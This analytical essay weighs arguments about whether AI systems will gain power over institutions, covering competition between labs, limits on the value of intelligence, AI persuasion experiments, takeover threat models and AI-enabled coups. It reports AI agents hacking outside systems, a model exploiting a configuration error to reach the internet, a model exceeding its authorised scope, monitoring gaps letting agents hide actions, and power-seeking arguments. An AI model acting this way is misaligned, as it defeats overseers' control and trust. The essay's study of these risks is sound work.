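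In this story, rivalry does more to stop people taking authority back from AI than to make them hand it over. OpenBrain's staff come to trust Agent-3 largely because its advice is good, as they might trust a new colleague, and they would do so without a rival. DeepCent matters most once they have doubts, because OpenBrain's lead is then too short to give them time to resolve those doubts. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) leaves even less time, with two strong competitors only one month behind OpenBrain.

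*AI 2027* has two endings, and in one of them OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, so the scenario doesn't present a permanent handover as inevitable. A detailed story can make each step seem natural without showing that the whole sequence is likely. Scott Alexander, one of the writers, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that the median outcome for such a forecast is "being totally humiliated". He took some comfort from the record of his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 forecast of the next five years he considered almost exactly right. Kokotajlo himself said he had got a bunch of things right and a bunch wrong.

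### What the laboratories did in 2026

AI laboratories face more of this competition than almost any other organisation, so their behaviour in 2026 partly tests the argument. In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to firm A's reasoning, since a company can stop without being overtaken only if it has a long lead.

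OpenAI's behaviour later in the year fits the argument less well. In July its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, and early evidence then suggested that its coming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls critical. For two weeks OpenAI paused one kind of training on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned training run stayed on hold after that, and that stricter security standards caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

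OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. On 23 October, it announced that training had resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days by the company's count, as reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In late September, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which according to Reuters had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

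Some industry leaders asked for slower AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

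The pauses are evidence against any version of the argument in which competition prevents every company from stopping. They are weaker evidence against a more moderate version, because they were short and followed incidents that had probably made continuing look risky too. Still, 11 days would use up more than a third of a one-month lead. The calls for a slower pace fit the two-firm game quite well. Two firms earning 7 each would both welcome an agreement that raised their earnings to 10 each, but either might still refuse to slow down first. Anthropic acted alone on the evaluators, though this probably set it back much less than a slowdown would have.

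This evidence is mainly about restraint in developing AI rather than in granting it authority. When a laboratory pauses training, it delays the next model, but the models already in use keep whatever authority people have given them. A bank could drop human review on the same day OpenAI stopped training. Likewise, Anthropic's weaker pledge doesn't show that institutions are handing decisions to AI. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to withholding authority, since customers can't delegate to a model they can't get, but they could still delegate to other models.

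OpenAI restricted what its agents could do inside the company. Help Net Security reports that it reduced their standing privileges, tightened network restrictions and suspended work in which models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then assessed each workload before allowing it to resume. When an alert suggests a serious breach, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules give staff the power to stop an AI system, and OpenAI adopted them while its rivals kept working.

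But AI now does much of the guarding. Automated investigators examine possible breaches before people do, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. OpenBrain makes a similar choice in *AI 2027*. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses when they reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, though The Straits Times reports that neither organisation had verified this.

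### Resistance and regulation

In most accounts of gradual handover, the public plays little part. Jedlička (2026) argues in an August critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, that this makes them implausible. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues, among others, of *technological determinism*, treating technology as if it developed by its own momentum and society merely adjusted. In their account, he says, every feedback loop worsens the loss of human influence. He describes several social mechanisms that could slow, reverse or redirect the process.

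People act on what they expect to happen. If depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, workers who expect AI to take their jobs may strike or demand new laws before it has taken many. Workers can also organise their resistance. The Luddites attacked textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that today's threatened workers are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Some people will grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will feel that AI limits their freedom and resist it. He imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

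He calls the most dramatic possibility a *social singularity*. A technological singularity is a supposed threshold in AI development after which everything changes. A social singularity is an upheaval caused by people expecting that threshold, and it is strong enough to redirect how AI is developed, used or governed. It could therefore happen before a technological singularity, and might even prevent one.

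The criticism is partly fair, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss some resistance. They argue that AI surveillance could let a government stop unrest before it became effective, and that companies would use their wealth to win over the public. *AI 2027* includes a furious public backlash after a whistleblower leaks the safety team's warning about Agent-4. Several of Jedlička's mechanisms could also work against people. He points out that early choices can be very hard to undo, as with Britain's railway gauge after the Gauge Act of 1846. The same would be true of a choice to rely on AI. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different approaches, which would leave each with rivals its own laws don't reach. And he admits that revolts like the Luddites' often had only a short-lived direct effect.

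Jedlička concedes that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. His argument is a reason to think a smooth and uniform handover is less likely, but it doesn't show that people would keep power.

Resistance would probably do most to preserve human control if it led to a penalty like the one in the two-firm game. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that regulation ended races to the bottom on safety in other industries. That precedent is encouraging for hospitals and banks, which have to obey the law wherever they do business, but it applies poorly to rival armies. Regulators may also find it harder to act on a gradual handover than on a dangerous product, because voters get angry about a boiler explosion but don't notice when a firm stops checking its AI after a year without mistakes.

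## The view that intellect adds little even with power

Competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI only if doing so is profitable, and some sceptics doubt that better thinking adds much profit. In the loan office example, they would expect the improvement per decision to stay small however clever the system became. A brilliant AI in charge of a ministry would soon finish the work that needed only cleverness, and would then have to wait for trials to end, find out things that nobody had written down, and win the consent of people who could refuse.

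The view that intellect adds little is about how much better institutions would perform, so it doesn't rule out their handing power to AI systems. A bank may delegate decisions to a system because it costs less than clerks, even if its decisions are no better than theirs.

### Knowledge and consent

In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Ceglowski rejects the idea that a machine could become far more intelligent than people and then take over the world. He asks how Stephen Hawking could get a reluctant cat into a carrier. Hawking could study the cat and plan ways to persuade it, but his intelligence would be no use if it still refused. Einstein could at least have tried force, but then his knowledge of physics would have mattered less than the cat's claws. Even guns may not be enough. In the 1930s, Australia sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus to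 help struggling farmers, but the emus scattered and the soldiers failed.

These examples are partly jokes, and they are better evidence about single encounters than about lasting control. The emus survived, but people still run the farms. A cat may win the fight over the carrier, yet its owner decides what it eats and whether it has kittens. An AI system in office would also have a budget and a staff, and it would deal with people, who understand offers and explanations, though how well AI persuades them is a separate question. Ceglowski's point holds wherever a plan needs people's cooperation and they are free to refuse. A perfect vaccination plan, for example, achieves little if half the country doesn't turn up.

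Ceglowski also argues that intelligence belongs to a civilisation more than to any one mind. He says that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to start making microchips again. Katja Grace argues similarly in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge that other people built over generations, and from systems such as banking that let huge numbers of people work together.

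If this view is right, a mind twice as clever as any person would get a larger share of the technology that everybody else already uses, rather than technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's most gifted mathematicians. An AI system that did the work of 100 of those people would have added the equivalent of 0.1% to the workforce.

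But developers can copy software, and a million copies of a system that could do one person's work would have outnumbered the project's staff ten to one. Grace accepts that the outcome depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total, and on how much of it serves their own aims. She also notes that some problems depend on the best individual solver, so adding more people doesn't help. An AI system only slightly better than the best mathematician could solve a mathematical problem that the whole of society could not.

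An AI system in a ministry could read most of what people have written, and Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at using that knowledge and at coordinating. They might still miss unwritten knowledge, some of which exists only in the layout of a factory. Grace considers social position a more important obstacle. A person's power varies enormously with whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or elect them president, and people may deny AI systems all of these. But this argument is about withholding power, so it loses its force once somebody puts the system in office.

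### Experiments and time

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei says that most people underestimate how radical AI's benefits could be, but he also takes the limits on intelligence seriously. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. Amodei wants people to think about the *marginal returns to intelligence* in the same way, asking how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same.

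His answer depends on what else a task needs. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on his argument, lists five limiting factors: experiments take time, some problems need data that nobody has collected, some systems are intrinsically complex, people may resist a change or have to stay involved in it, and nobody can alter the laws of physics.

A made-up project shows how much the first of these matters. Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, three of them for thinking and seven for trials. If AI makes the thinking *k* times as fast and the trials *m* times as fast, the project takes

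3/*k* + 7/*m* years.

With unlimited intelligence and unchanged trials, the first term disappears and the project takes seven years, a speed-up of 10/7, or 1.43. Doubling the speed of thought gives a speed-up of 1.18 and a tenfold increase gives 1.37, so increases beyond tenfold add little.

The result changes if intelligence also improves the trials. Suppose the seven years are two trials of three and a half years each, and the first fails because the researchers picked the wrong compound. A better scientist might pick the right one first. A still better one might also find an early sign in the blood that shows whether the drug works, so the remaining trial could end sooner.

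| Change | Thinking (years) | Trials (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Thinking takes half the time | 1.5 | 7 | 1.18 |
| Thinking takes no time | 0 | 7 | 1.43 |
| The researchers also avoid the failed trial | 0 | 3.5 | 2.86 |
| They also cut the remaining trial to two years | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Unlimited intelligence therefore makes the project 1.43 times as fast if the time spent on trials is fixed, or 5 times as fast if some of that time is due to not knowing enough. Some of the waiting is certainly fixed. If a side effect takes two years to appear, no trial design can reveal it in two months, although a better theory of the drug might predict it. A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* suggests that human-like robots could make real-life experiments at least ten times as fast. This would greatly speed up laboratory work that is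 slow because people do it by hand, but it wouldn't make a patient's body react to a drug sooner.

The calculation also covers only one project. If a company can't run 50 projects at once because it has too few good scientists, AI could multiply the number of new drugs without shortening any project by much. The company would then run short of patients and clinics, as the air force ran short of planes.

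Experiments in government are harder to shorten. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are hard limits on how fast anyone can gain new social knowledge, because societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow a rapid expansion of experiments on people. The AI Futures Project replies that this assumes future AI systems will need as much data as current ones. Self-driving cars took decades to learn what some teenagers learn in ten or twenty hours, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. An AI system might also learn about society from history books, or from the hundreds of millions of conversations people have with chatbots every day. These are reasonable grounds for thinking a government could need fewer experiments, but they don't show that each one would take less time. For example, the effect of a primary school reform on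 adult earnings can't be measured until the pupils are adults.

Amodei calls it implausible that better-than-human intelligence "will add very little", in a passage reproduced on the website Brothers Judd. He can think of hundreds of scientific and social problems where a large group of very clever people would drastically speed up progress, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyse it, for instance by directing teams of humans. His optimism therefore depends partly on AI systems having power, because systems that weren't allowed to direct a laboratory would speed up only the thinking.

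He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. In a footnote quoted in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, he expects such systems to keep getting smarter quickly, but thinks factors other than intelligence will eventually limit their effect on the rest of science. A reader there objects that he gives no reason for AI to stop at the level of the best humans. The objection misses part of his point, because in the drug example even an infinite mind has to wait for the trials. But it matters for the size of *m*, since a mind well beyond the best scientists might redesign experiments in ways they wouldn't think of.

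### Decisions with no best answer

Officials often have several aims that conflict, whereas a drug trial has an agreed aim. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) argue that intelligence can't resolve the conflict for them. They are replying to writers who expect a very capable AI system to replace most of a bureaucracy and carry out its leader's orders faithfully. They quote the computer scientist Ben Recht, who says that "you can't optimize a trade-off". In the Second World War, for example, America's War Production Board had to divide materials between the armed forces and civilians, with no common unit for comparing a tank with a family's car.

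A better mind could still be useful to the board. Suppose one plan yields 100 tanks and 500 cars, and another yields 80 tanks and 700 cars. Nobody can calculate which is better until somebody decides how many cars a tank is worth. But if a cleverer planner found a way to make 110 tanks and 750 cars from the same steel, everyone who wanted tanks and cars would prefer it. Intellect can add a good deal by finding such plans. Once the board can't get more of one thing without giving up some of another, the choice between plans is political.

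Farrell and Shalizi also argue that AI models, like markets and bureaucracies, are *social technologies*, ways of organising relations between people that work by simplifying. A price or a census category leaves out most of the facts so that strangers can deal with one another on a large scale. Language models simplify vast collections of text, and developers train them to do well on average, which makes them do worse in unusual cases. For example, a good official who sees an odd claim for benefits may realise that the rule needs rethinking, while an AI system may confidently apply the rule without noticing that anything is odd.

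An AI system at the top of a government would also depend on what people below told it. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. A cleverer planner might well have doubted the figures, but to correct them it would have needed someone in the provinces willing to report the truth. Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to keep misleading their superiors when those superiors use AI to assess them, for example by writing documents designed to make the AI's reports flattering.

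Farrell and Shalizi support this view only in part. They say they aren't predicting the future, and they describe some possible benefits as extraordinary. An AI system could combine papers in a Nebraska field office with statistics gathered in Florida and discover something that the organisation knew without realising it. They object to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system would do away with politics. A government could use AI to transform its work and still face the same quarrels over whose interests come first.

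### What clever people achieve

Grace finds little sign that the cleverest people run the world, as one might expect if intellect were a great source of power. She estimates that people with an IQ of 130, which about one person in 44 reaches, can expect to earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people with average IQs. Elected representatives appear to be only modestly cleverer than the people they represent. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force anywhere.

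These earnings figures understate what intelligence contributes, because they measure only what a person gets to keep. A scientist who finds a cheap vaccine may save millions of lives on an ordinary salary. The figures are also better evidence of how people get power than of what they do with it. Voters and company boards choose leaders partly for charm, loyalty and connections, so a clever person may never reach an office where intelligence would matter. To test whether intellect adds little *once people have power*, researchers would have to compare more and less intelligent people in the same office, with similar budgets and problems.

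One common objection to applying evidence about people to AI is that people differ too little from one another for the comparison to reveal much. Grace answers with chess ratings, on which a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart, and rough guesses put an amateur between 400 and 2,800 points above someone who moves at random. The human range is therefore a large part of the whole scale. Computers took about four decades to cross it, from amateur play in the 1950s to the level of the world champion in 1997.

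Her answer shows that people differ widely in skill at one game, but it doesn't show what would happen beyond the human range in politics or science. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the average, so at the top of Grace's estimate each standard deviation is worth $9,250 a year. Extending the line to a mind 20 standard deviations above average would predict extra earnings of $185,000 a year. That prediction isn't credible, because there are no people anywhere near that point to check it against.

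AI systems also differ from people in ways that people don't differ from each other. The cleverest minister has one body, sleeps at night and forgets most of what she reads. An AI minister could read every file in the department and work on a thousand of them at once. Even if extra cleverness brought no benefit, working faster and on many files at once might, and data on human IQ can't measure that benefit.

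Comparisons between species don't settle how much intellect adds. The AI Futures Project says Mozart was plainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, and that nobody could make good predictions about either without knowing this. Grace points out that elephants don't rule gnats. People have far more power than chimpanzees, but she suggests some of the difference may come from our ability to communicate and so build up knowledge. AI systems trained on human writing start with much of that knowledge, so the comparison with chimpanzees may overstate what they would gain from extra intelligence alone.

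### Forecasting as a test

The value of a better mind also depends on how much room for improvement people have left. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, for example. Grace thinks that forks are perhaps 95% as good as they can be, and that AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can. She guesses that many tasks have a lot of room for improvement, though she doesn't find this obvious. Contests are different because the other side can improve too. A brilliant AI prosecutor would win more cases until the defence hired an equally brilliant AI, after which the courts might convict about as many people as before.

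The newsletter Noahpinion quotes a more general conjecture, that increasing intelligence is like making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a sphere, further work hardly changes it. On this view, clever people are close to the limit but haven't quite reached it, and machines will still have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall. But the conjecture is hard to test without an agreed measure of how close a mind is to that limit.

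Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about elections is easier to check. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think that chance plays a large part in such events, which leaves an irreducible error in any forecast, and that people are already close to this limit.

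The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, shows what they mean. It is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose that a certain kind of government falls within a year 60% of the time, and that nobody can tell which ones will. The best forecast is always 60%, and its average score is

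0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24.

A team that always says 70% scores 0.25. A perfect forecaster would beat it by only 4%, however intelligent that forecaster was.

But the amount of irreducible error depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose that half of these governments are fragile and fall 90% of the time, while the other half fall 30% of the time. Somebody who could tell the two groups apart would score 0.15 on average, far better than 0.24. People disagree about how many distinctions of this sort trained teams still miss, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they miss very few. In a later statement quoted in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, they say that forecasting doesn't benefit from massive computation the way chess does, and that trained teams with fairly simple tools can achieve almost all the accuracy that is possible.

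A fair test would follow the prediction's terms by having AI systems compete on geopolitical questions against teams of trained people using simple tools. First place in one season of the Metaculus Cup, a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus, wouldn't be enough, because an AI system could win by beating people who entered alone or by doing well on questions about other subjects. It could also win by luck. If 50 of 500 equally skilled entrants were AI systems, one of the 50 would win about one season in ten. Repeated wins over trained teams on hundreds of political questions would be strong evidence against the prediction.

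Even then, people might disagree about what "meaningfully" means. Narayanan and Kapoor set no margin, and they admit they are unsure how much allowance to make for known human weaknesses, such as a tendency to be over- or underconfident. They also don't say exactly which tools count as simple. If the human team may consult a language model, the contest is between an AI system and people using one, who could tie by copying the model's answers.

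The AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level, since evolution didn't select people for accurate forecasting. The group also points out that the best available forecasting has improved within a lifetime, and that someone writing in 1980 might have taken professional pundits for the limit. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began measuring forecasts statistically around 1985 and later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who beat the previous best. Around 2015, Metaculus developed ways of weighting many people's forecasts so that the crowd outperformed individuals.

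This history is a good reason to distrust any claim that the current best is the best possible, but it doesn't show how much improvement remains. The AI Futures Project concedes that there may not be very much room for improvement in forecasting, which it calls a well-chosen example, but it expects more in fields such as energy generation. A correct prediction about the limits of election forecasting would therefore be weak evidence about the limits of engineering.

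AI could still have a large effect on government even if it were no cleverer than the best people. Trained forecasting teams are scarce, and most officials make decisions without consulting one. If an AI system merely matched such a team at a few pence a question, a ministry could get a good forecast before every decision. The benefit would come from the number of decisions improved.

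## The view that AI needs no grant of power

Some people expect AI to matter whether or not institutions give it authority. An AI system could advise people who choose to consult it, such as a minister who can ask a chatbot for a forecast without her ministry's permission. It could also persuade people who hadn't asked for its opinion, or acquire money and computers through its own skill. If any of these routes works well enough, withholding authority from AI systems would limit their effects much less than Narayanan and Kapoor hope.

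### Advice

Doctors have taken up AI quickly. In *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), the American Medical Association reports that 81% of the physicians in its latest survey use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. Much of this is paperwork, but some doctors are in effect asking AI for advice when they have it summarise research and standards of care. The share who use it this way rose by 26 percentage points from the previous survey, to 39%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*.

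The survey may overstate use. The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption* notes that participation was voluntary, and doctors who like AI may have been more willing to answer. The survey also covers all AI, including tools that a hospital chose and bought, so it doesn't show how many doctors consult chatbots on their own initiative.

The AI Futures Project cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used it daily or several times a week. The group adds that people often use AI against company policy. A law firm may not learn that one of its lawyers uses a chatbot until she cites a case the chatbot invented. Like the surveys of doctors, these figures don't show how often an AI's answer changes a decision.

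Politicians consult chatbots too. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French LeChat for a second opinion. Min (2025), in *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*, reports that he asked them what others had done and whether to take the completely opposite view. Critics replied that Swedes had elected him, not ChatGPT. His press secretary said he used them as a sounding board and gave them no security-sensitive information.

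A prime minister who uses a chatbot as a sounding board can ignore it, but it may still affect which options he considers. A chatbot's output can also have effects through rights that somebody else holds. Olle Thorell, a member of Sweden's parliament, used ChatGPT to write 180 questions to ministers, whose staff had to answer them within a set time because Thorell had a right to an answer.

### The tariff formula

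The most consequential alleged case is still the American tariffs of April 2025, which matched a calculation that four chatbots recommended. Nobody has proved that AI was involved. If a country sells America $100 billion of goods a year and buys $60 billion, America's $40 billion deficit is 40% of its imports from that country, and the formula sets the tariff at half of that, or 20%. The White House published a version with extra Greek letters, but Roberts (2025) points out in *Trump's tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why* that two of them stood for 0.25 and 4, which multiply to 1 and so change nothing.

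The chatbots suggested the calculation when people asked for an easy way to fix trade deficits, and Roberts says the best guess so far is that officials used AI. A White House spokesman insisted that officials had calculated tariff and non-tariff barriers, but Confino (2025) reports that the US trade representative's office acknowledged the deficit method in a memo, saying that working out the full effect of each country's trade policies was too complex, "if not impossible".

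The agreement between the chatbots is weaker evidence than it looks. Four systems may have produced the same shortcut because it is the obvious one, and a hurried official could have thought of it unaided. If an official did get the formula from a chatbot, he may have ignored the warnings, which were the most intelligent part of the answer. Futurism's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI* quotes Grok, one of the four, warning that the method risked retaliation and higher costs for American consumers, and says that Claude, another of the four, added the same caveats.

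### Why ignoring advice may not be enough

One objection to the idea that AI can have influence by giving advice is that people can ignore it, as the restaurant inspectors often did. Someone who always follows an AI's advice has given it real authority, but most people presumably don't always do so.

Supporters of this view reply that a popular chatbot can have a large effect even if each person usually ignores it. Suppose that 10 million people ask about an election and the answers change one vote in 100, or 100,000 votes. If each voter had asked a different friend, and each friend was independently as likely to favor one side as the other, most of the changes would cancel out, and one side would typically gain a few hundred votes more than the other. But if everybody asks the same model and it favors one side, that side gains all 100,000 votes.

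Friends aren't really independent, since they watch the same television, and a newspaper can also tell millions of people the same thing. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can answer each reader's own question and respond to doubts. People can also choose between rival chatbots, which would reduce the effect if the rivals disagreed, but the tariff experiments suggest that they sometimes agree. This kind of influence doesn't require the AI to want anything, or even to be right, so it is better evidence that AI can have power than that its *intellect* matters.

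### Persuasion

A persuader can try to change the minds of people who disagree and have not asked for advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations meant to persuade typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

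The human persuaders had strong incentives. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
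| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the first two experiments, AI also won over 48% of the people who had started out against a proposal, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any stage of their old conversations. The coached debaters still trailed AI by 4.1 points.

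The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

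Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to have come from speed rather than deeper understanding. Producing 37 relevant claims on demand takes a lot of knowledge, but participants were poor at noticing false claims, so a system that knew less and invented more might do nearly as well in a contest like this.

### Do donations test the prediction?

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could then give any part of the bonus to that charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

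The AI clearly beat trained canvassers, at least in writing, which seems to count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people against their own self-interest. But it is doubtful that giving to charity is acting against one's self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this objection to an earlier test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus. People often donate voluntarily, so a donor may be doing what she wanted anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues also describe their £1 donation as low-stakes.

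In a better test, the loss would benefit nobody else. Researchers could give people £10 and let them swap it for £5. Canvassers would earn a bonus for each swap they secured, and the AI would be instructed to secure as many as it could. If the AI secured far more swaps than the canvassers, that would be strong evidence against the prediction. Even this wouldn't show whether AI could talk an engineer into disabling a safeguard, because no ethical experiment can put that much at risk.

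The prediction rested partly on the claim that raw speed helps with few real tasks. The experiments weaken that claim, because speed mattered a great deal in these conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the AI showed no advantage at human speed, but nobody outside a laboratory has to slow an AI down.

The AI Futures Project applies its argument about forecasting to persuasion, asking whether someone who had seen only their own village could have predicted someone as persuasive as Ronald Reagan. The results support the group's doubt that people have reached the limit of persuasion. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's, and the best human's was 9.9 points, four fewer than the AI's. However, no experienced politicians or negotiators took part.

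A stronger objection to the persuasion route is that the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

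An effect that fades within months could still swing a vote held the next day, but lasting influence would probably take repeated conversations. A persuader also has to reach people and hold their attention, and these participants were paid to stay. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so the companies that run the most popular ones can do this more easily than a political campaign could. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such companies could bias public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

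### Acquisition

An AI system might also get resources for itself. The best-known version of this argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Bales presents it, some AI systems will pursue goals, either because people find such systems useful or because training produces them by accident. Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all have a reason to seek them. Systems that were far more capable than people, and more numerous, could be very good at getting them. Unless developers learn to give AI systems goals that respect people, the systems may use what they get in ways that harm us.

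How much power a system would seek depends on its goal. A stock-trading program that must advise on one trade within the next minute has little use for a large amount of money. A program that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, would always benefit from more money and would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

Bales finds several gaps in the argument that this would disempower people. An AI system could gain without anyone losing. If it invented a better way of mining, for example, there might be more metal for everybody. And because people would fight back against force, perhaps with AI systems of their own, a self-interested system might do better by trading with them.

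A weak AI system couldn't control people, but a strong enough one might not try, because it would have little to gain from their labour and little to fear from their resistance. Bales calls the range of capability in between a Goldilocks zone and doubts that anyone knows whether it exists. A system above that range could still do great harm by taking the resources people need to live.

Bales ends by listing ten claims on which the case for radical disempowerment relies. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, all ten would be true only about 11% of the time. That figure is too low an estimate of the argument's chances, since Bales says that not all ten have to be true and that some would probably be true or false together. He concludes that the matter is unsettled, but guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

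One of the ten claims in the takeover argument that Bales examines is that people will voluntarily hand substantial power to AI systems. The argument assumes that people have already put AI into armies and markets, so it is only partly about AI that needs no grant of power. A version that assumed no such grant would start with a system that has only its skill and an internet connection.

In 2026, AI agents from more than one company got into outside computer systems without authorisation. This shows that a skilled AI system can gain access nobody meant to give it, but keeping that access is harder. An owner who notices the intrusion can disconnect the machine, and a bank can freeze an account. An AI system that wanted lasting wealth would need people to keep honouring its claim to that wealth.

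Bales notes that an AI system could direct human labour without force by becoming rich and employing people. Thousands of employees would each give the system a little power in return for wages, without any government or board deciding to empower it, and any one of them who refused would be easy to replace.

### The people who command the AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry more about a few people using AI systems to take power than about AI systems taking it for themselves. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, they argue that AI systems better than top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could let a small group seize control of a country, even an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to do this.

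*AI-enabled coups* shares a premise with Kulveit and colleagues, that even dictators depend on people who might refuse their orders. In *Tom Davidson*, an interview with Gultasli, Davidson adds that people can also resist without openly refusing. If a president ordered mass surveillance of doubtful legality, officials could question the order or carry it out very slowly. But developers could program AI workers to obey completely, and a leader with enough of them would no longer need the people who might refuse.

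The three name two dangers besides AI workers loyal to a single leader. The first is that an AI system could have a secret loyalty. For instance, the head of an AI company might train a model to serve him and then sell it to the army. The second is that a few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. Davidson thinks this could happen without a plot, because a company may prefer to keep its best systems for its own research, or a government may restrict them as too dangerous to release. Perhaps only a few hundred or a few thousand people would then control them.

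A coup that relied on AI soldiers would first need an army that had deployed them. Institutions would therefore have granted the power, though not to the person who ended up using it. They could still prevent the coup by keeping enough human soldiers or by building AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Exclusive access to advanced AI is harder for institutions to guard against, because a company can use its own hacking system without asking any ministry to adopt it.

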